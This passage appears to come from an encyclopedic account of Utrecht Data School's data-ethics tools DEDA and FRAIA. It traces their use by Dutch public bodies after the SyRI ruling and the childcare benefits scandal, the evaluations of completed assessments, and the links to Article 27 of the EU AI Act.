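The school also treats its workshops as fieldwork, and DEDA is the clearest case of entrepreneurial research. At least two researchers attend each workshop, so that one can take notes while the other moderates. They record what participants say, how they justify their actions and how they treat one another, and later code the notes by theme. By 2022 the school had held 63 workshops, and Siffels and colleagues analysed the notes from 11 of them.

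The researchers learned things that officials would be unlikely to put in a policy document. At one large municipality, the data protection officer first heard of a project at the workshop, and afterwards he told the researchers that he would never approve it. Nobody else there could explain why the project needed its techniques, except that an outside firm had recommended them. At another organisation, the participants thought they were only modernising a government website. When they discussed showing each citizen a different version, they realised that this affected equal access to public information and that they had no mandate to make that decision.

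Siffels and colleagues conclude that officials who know little about data tend to miss the ethical and political questions in a project. Eleven workshops are too few to establish how common this is, and organisations that ask for an ethics workshop are probably more concerned about ethics than most. But the cases show how a political choice can be mistaken for a technical one.

The arrangement raises a question of consent. Siffels and colleagues call the participants "research subjects" and thank the municipalities for allowing a detailed look at their projects, but do not describe how they asked the participants themselves. A municipality cannot consent for its employees, and someone whose manager has sent them to a workshop may find it awkward to refuse. The chapter leaves out names and calls municipalities only small, medium or large, but it gives the date of each workshop it quotes, so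 colleagues who were there could probably work out who said that the alderwoman had never been properly informed.

The fees are less of a threat to the moderators' independence than they might appear. The moderators describe themselves as honest brokers, the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who set out the options and leave the choice to others. They refuse to certify a project as ethical, and they publish findings that reflect badly on their clients and their own product. But they also offer expert opinions during the discussion, which partly shapes the behaviour they are observing, so their notes are better evidence of what officials can notice with help than of what they would notice alone.

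### Licences and later versions

DEDA soon spread beyond the school's workshops. Zaanstad, a town north of Amsterdam, made it compulsory for all predictive data projects in September 2017 without having contacted the school. By 2021 more than 30 Dutch government organisations were using it. The Association of Dutch Municipalities bought a licence to promote data ethics among the country's 355 municipalities and hired a DEDA adviser. A consulting firm and one of DEDA's main developers, who works freelance, also took licences. Schäfer and van Schie explain that the school licensed DEDA because it could not meet the demand and did not want to do routine consulting. The school trains the licensees, who help it collect data on DEDA's effects.

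The current version is 4.0, with a Dutch poster from October 2025 and an English handbook, Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid* (2026). It adds questions about the climate, dependence on suppliers, and employees who lose skills because software takes over their work. Participants now write down their values before they start. At the end they stick each value on the part of the poster where the project serves it best, and if one fits nowhere, they discuss whether to change the project. Utrecht University (2025) announced a separate version for the media, which the school was developing with the publisher DPG Media for use from 2026.

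### The limits of a voluntary discussion

The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, criticised the nature of DEDA's questions in a white paper on ethics guidelines. Franzke and colleagues reply that broad, open questions are a good way to start a debate, which DEDA does better than giving clear-cut answers. This is a reasonable defence of a teaching tool, but it is little use to an official who needs to know whether a project is acceptable. They also raise their own objection, that two teams may decide similar cases differently, and hope that discussing individual cases will gradually lead to best practices and then to general rules.

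The school's lists of recommended participants do not include residents. Siffels and colleagues describe a small municipality that wanted to predict who would get into debt and offer them help. The officials worried throughout that turning up at someone's door would seem patronising. They kept asking what would make the citizen happy, but had to guess the answer.

Making DEDA compulsory does not solve the problem of reluctant organisations. When a large municipality required an ethical assessment for every data project, project managers called the workshop a "moetje", something to get over and done with. Some responded to the objections raised there by improving how they presented the project, for instance by calling it a pilot, without changing its design. Siffels and colleagues connect this with ethics washing, in which an organisation examines its own ethics to keep others out of the discussion.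 They tell participants that a workshop cannot replace a political debate, and say most accept this.

Politicians, however, almost never ask for one. In its 2021 report, Utrecht Data School found that the initiative usually comes from a single employee or a small group who have noticed that nobody is giving guidance on ethics. The group then has to carry out its action points itself, even when they concern the whole organisation, such as deciding who is responsible for data projects. The school warns that the enthusiasm soon dies out unless managers and politicians take up the subject.

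## The fundamental rights assessment and advice to Dutch public bodies, 2020 to 2026

DEDA lets an organisation judge a project by the organisation's own values. Two affairs gave the Dutch state reason to want a stricter test. In one, the District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 against SyRI, a system public bodies used to find possible fraud by combining data on residents' work, benefits, taxes and housing. The state had not disclosed how the system selected people, so nobody could check it. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the right to private life.

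The childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large sums back. The software that selected applications for checks had used nationality as a risk indicator. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom (2025) cites both cases as evidence that algorithms without good safeguards can lead to bias, discrimination and arbitrary treatment.

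Discrimination was already illegal, but as the government later explained to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, legal requirements are general for good reasons and officials need someone to translate them into practice. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations therefore commissioned Utrecht University to write the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch), which was published in 2021 and translated into English in 2022.

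Utrecht University's *IAMA makes careful decision about deployment of algorithms possible* lists four authors: Janneke Gerards, professor of fundamental rights, and Schäfer, Iris Muis and Arthur Vankan of the Data School. The document does not explain how they divided the work, but its notes give some indication. The test of fundamental rights draws heavily on Gerards's earlier legal research. The notes cite Schäfer once, for a 2013 publication with two colleagues, to support letting affected citizens take part. The consultancy Dialogic's *Development Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms* (2022) also describes FRAIA as its joint product with the university.

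### Why, what and how

The first version of the assessment has 57 questions in four parts. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) specifies who should help to answer each one. A team begins with the problem it wants to solve and considers whether it needs an algorithm. It has to state its aims precisely enough to measure the results against them later. "Protection of national security" is too vague, but cutting four full-time jobs next year by automating text analysis is specific enough. The team also lists the public values at stake, decides who is responsible and plans how the organisation could stop using the algorithm. The project should end at this stage if the algorithm is likely to affect fundamental rights without a sufficiently clear legal basis, or if the organisation cannot settle who is responsible for it,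 because the organisation must not use the algorithm in either case.

The second part deals with the data and the algorithm. One example is a program trained to tell huskies from wolves on equal numbers of pictures of each. It learned to recognise the background instead, because the wolves mostly stood in snow and the huskies on grass. Rules that people write can fail too. A program that checks whether drivers have paid their parking fines might look for the payment reference only in the proper box, and count anyone who typed it in the comments box as not having paid. The team has to establish how often such errors occur and whether that rate is acceptable for the program's purpose. A medical test that is 99 per cent accurate may be worthless if the remaining 1 per cent are patients with a fatal disease whom it classed as healthy.

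The third part covers what officials do with the output: which decisions depend on it, whether staff have the knowledge and authority to overrule it, what the organisation tells the public and who audits the system. It opens with the claim that an algorithm has no undesired effects in itself, because these always come from its use, its context or the decisions attached to it. This is odd in a document Schäfer co-wrote, since his book *Bastard Culture!* argues that design steers people whether or not they notice. The assessment's questions are closer to the book, because the whole second part examines choices designers make before anyone uses the system.

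### The test of fundamental rights

In the fourth part, the team takes every right that the algorithm may affect through seven steps:

1. It identifies the right, using a list of personal rights, freedoms, equality rights and procedural rights. It must always consider equal treatment, data protection and good administration.
2. It looks for specific legislation. Where a law already covers the matter completely, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does for personal data, the team applies that law and can skip the remaining steps.
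3. It grades the infringement red, yellow or green, depending on how close it comes to the core of the right. In the pandemic, for instance, a full lockdown enforced with fines would have been red and a duty to report an event green.
4. It states the objectives.
5. It asks whether the algorithm is a suitable way to achieve them.
6. It asks whether the algorithm is necessary, or whether some other means would infringe the right less.
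7. It weighs the objectives against the infringement that remains.

The colour determines how much evidence the team needs in the later steps. The document applies the test to a fictitious algorithm that predicts social security fraud, and the results differ for two of the rights involved.

| Step | Indirect discrimination by national origin | Right to an effective remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | General Equal Treatment Act | General Administrative Law Act |
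| Seriousness | Red: certain groups face checks sooner, which can stigmatise them | Green: people can appeal, though they may find it harder to know what to contest |
| Objectives | Fighting fraud, good use of public money, efficiency | The same |
| Suitability | Yes | Yes |
| Necessity | Yes, but only with mitigating measures | Yes, with extra attention to explaining decisions |
| Balance | No: the stigma outweighs the benefits | Yes |

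One failure stops the project in its current form. The team can then add safeguards or choose another method and go through the questions again. The example leaves the reasons for suitability blank, which amounts to assuming that the software finds fraud. In a real case, whether it does would be one of the hardest questions, and a red grade calls for rigorous evidence.

The authors concede that no grade is objectively right and that the final weighing has no hard criteria. An official who badly wants the software can therefore choose yellow and find the balance reasonable, but has to write down the reasons, which others can then dispute.

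This test is FRAIA's main addition to DEDA. An organisation can choose its own values but not the rights of the people it deals with. FRAIA also suggests, as an option, putting some questions to a citizen panel or an interest group, neither of which appears in the school's lists of participants for DEDA. FRAIA takes much more time than DEDA, and slides from a Council of Europe (2024) webinar recommend it specifically for high-risk algorithms, alongside other measures such as competent lawmakers and inspectors.

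### Parliament asks for a duty

FRAIA was voluntary. Amnesty International objected in *Xenophobic Machines*, its October 2021 report on the benefits scandal, that officials still had no obligation to map human rights risks in advance. It called for a binding test before and during the use of algorithmic systems.

In 2022 the Tweede Kamer adopted a motion calling on the government to make FRAIA compulsory before anyone uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them (Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt, 2026). A 2023 motion called for central government to enter all its high-risk algorithms in the public register and assess them with FRAIA. That year the state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, also promised the upper house that human rights tests of AI would be carried out, repeated and published.

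A motion creates no legal duty, but some officials began to prepare for one. In July 2022 an employee told colleagues that they would have to get ready to use such an assessment and proposed a meeting after the summer, according to e-mails that the province of South Holland (Provincie Zuid-Holland) released after a freedom of information request. Schäfer says in Aarhus University's interview *Mirko Schäfer* that a large majority in parliament wanted to make FRAIA mandatory for all public management organisations. This is slightly too broad, because the 2022 motion covered only algorithms that evaluate people or help decide about them, and the 2023 motion covered only central government.

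### Trials and an outside evaluation

From autumn 2023 to spring 2024, public bodies tried out FRAIA on 15 of their algorithms. The Data School ran these trials for the ministry with the Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of IT specialists within central government. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis et al., 2024) reports that participants arrived sceptical and left pleasantly surprised. But they struggled to find a time when everyone could attend, wanted fewer questions and often did not know when an answer was good enough. The report recommends a short preliminary scan and in-person sessions with a moderator. Because one of FRAIA's authors co-wrote the report, the complaints are probably more informative than the praise.

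The ministry then hired a consultancy, Hooghiemstra & Partners, to examine completed assessments. It invited dozens of organisations to take part, and five of them supplied ten documents. Blijden and colleagues checked whether each of the 570 answers addressed the question. Four assessments were good, but the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. In three cases the evaluators could not tell what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, and in four the answer on the legal basis was incomplete. In the test of fundamental rights, 35 per cent of the answers were incomplete. Teams often described the effects on their own organisation when asked about citizens, and several answered "very open" when asked how open they could be about the algorithm.

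The same organisations had completed their privacy assessments well, which suggests that they knew data protection law better than other human rights law. The evaluators did not check whether the answers were true, and ten documents are too few to generalise from. But organisations that volunteer their documents probably consider them good, so the average assessment may be worse than these.

Blijden and colleagues also defend FRAIA. All the organisations started an ethical discussion that they said they had hardly had before, and the evaluators conclude that an organisation can have a useful conversation and still complete the form poorly. That is plausible and matches the experience with DEDA. But the conversation does little to help a resident who later wants to know why an algorithm selected her, because she has only the form. The evaluators recommend a shorter document with more emphasis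 on the fundamental rights test, a preliminary scan, and guidance on difficult subjects such as bias.

### The 2026 version and the EU's AI Act

A revised FRAIA appeared in February 2026, ten days before the evaluation and too late for the evaluators to consider it. In the new version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) credit Schäfer only as an author of the 2021 version. They streamlined the questions and moved the longer explanations to a separate document. The new version recommends that a group of four to seven people, including at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, meet for about five hours over three sessions.

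In a new final part, the team writes a recommendation on whether and under what conditions to use the algorithm. The team can submit it to the responsible manager or politician, who must also decide whether to accept any remaining risks. This is a sensible change, because DEDA's action points often stayed with the employees who had organised the workshop.

Gerards and colleagues warn that FRAIA can be hard to apply to generative AI. Public bodies almost always get such systems from an outside supplier, and usually cannot find out what data the model was trained on or what biases it has. A general-purpose system also lacks the single clear purpose that the assessment needs, so a team can hardly judge whether the system is suitable, necessary or proportionate.

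The revision also prepares for Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, which requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk AI systems. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Symbols in the new FRAIA mark the questions that correspond to these requirements. FRAIA goes further than Article 27's list because its last step is to judge whether the objectives justify the infringement.

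Blijden and colleagues expected the Article 27 duty to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed it. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 27 concerns systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in decisions about benefits, so Dutch public bodies have until December 2027.

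### Courses and advice

Many public bodies want their employees to learn to use FRAIA, and the school trains some of them to teach their colleagues. Schäfer told ten Berge that these train-the-trainer courses help spread FRAIA, and that courses arranged through the school's own contacts work much better than those offered on the university's website. The school also published a booklet of cases, van den Berg and van Berkel (2025), in *Algoritmes in actie*, which Schäfer helped edit. The school therefore has a commercial interest in compulsory assessments, though a modest one, since anyone can download FRAIA for free.

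Schäfer mentions a report in which Rotterdam's municipal audit office advised public organisations to use the school's tools when they start working with algorithms. He also says that the Norwegian guidelines for preventing discrimination in AI draw on FRAIA, and that a Finnish government agency has introduced DEDA in Finland.

The Digitale Raadgever, or Digital Advisor, is a tool for elected councillors that came out of the Dataworkplace, the joint programme with local authorities. The researchers had noticed in conversations that councillors did not regard big data and AI as political issues, especially not local ones, so they made a cheat sheet of critical questions to ask about data projects. The municipality they intended it for had doubts. They tested it in other municipalities and went back with the results. Politicians had almost never asked for DEDA, and councillors who do not see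 data projects as a political issue may not use the cheat sheet either.

Schäfer also sits on the analytics advisory council of the Ministry of Finance, which includes the tax authority, whose software played a part in the benefits scandal. He and his colleagues serve on similar panels and ethics committees for municipalities, provinces and national bodies. Much of this work begins informally. He gives lectures, explains data issues to journalists who may not quote him, and drinks "many cups of coffee" with people before one of them commissions anything. He sees this partly as work needed to find clients and partly as an academic's duty to share knowledge.

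### Posts and public views

On 1 March 2022 the Data School became part of Utrecht's Centre for Digital Humanities. Schäfer leads the school for the Faculty of Science and Karin van Es for the Faculty of Humanities. Schäfer was an assistant professor of media and culture studies and is now associate professor of AI, data and society in the Department of Information and Computing Sciences, while keeping his place in media studies. From 2022 to 2025 he was also a visiting professor at the University of Helsinki.

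On his website in 2020, Schäfer recommended a newspaper investigation of a Florida sheriff who used an algorithm to predict who would commit crimes. He called the algorithm "inherently flawed" and blamed the police force as much as the technology for the harassment that followed. He noted that crime had also fallen in the surrounding counties, which undermined the claim that the programme had worked. That year he also said many coronavirus apps were useless for their purpose and liable to undermine fundamental rights.

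In the Aarhus interview, from his time in Helsinki, he is more concerned with who makes the decisions. Public administrations, schools and hospitals depend on cloud services, and he argues that this affects citizens even when they do not notice, for instance when a public body cannot leave its supplier. He wants citizens to be represented in decisions about regulating and buying such services.

He sees the beginnings of this in public registers of algorithms, municipal ethics committees that include citizens, and city councils that scrutinise contracts with suppliers. He thinks these adapt traditional checks and balances to a digital society, and that they also need journalists who understand both technology and business. He also gives the example of school boards, where well-informed parents might question the purchase of Google Classroom and ask for open-source software instead.
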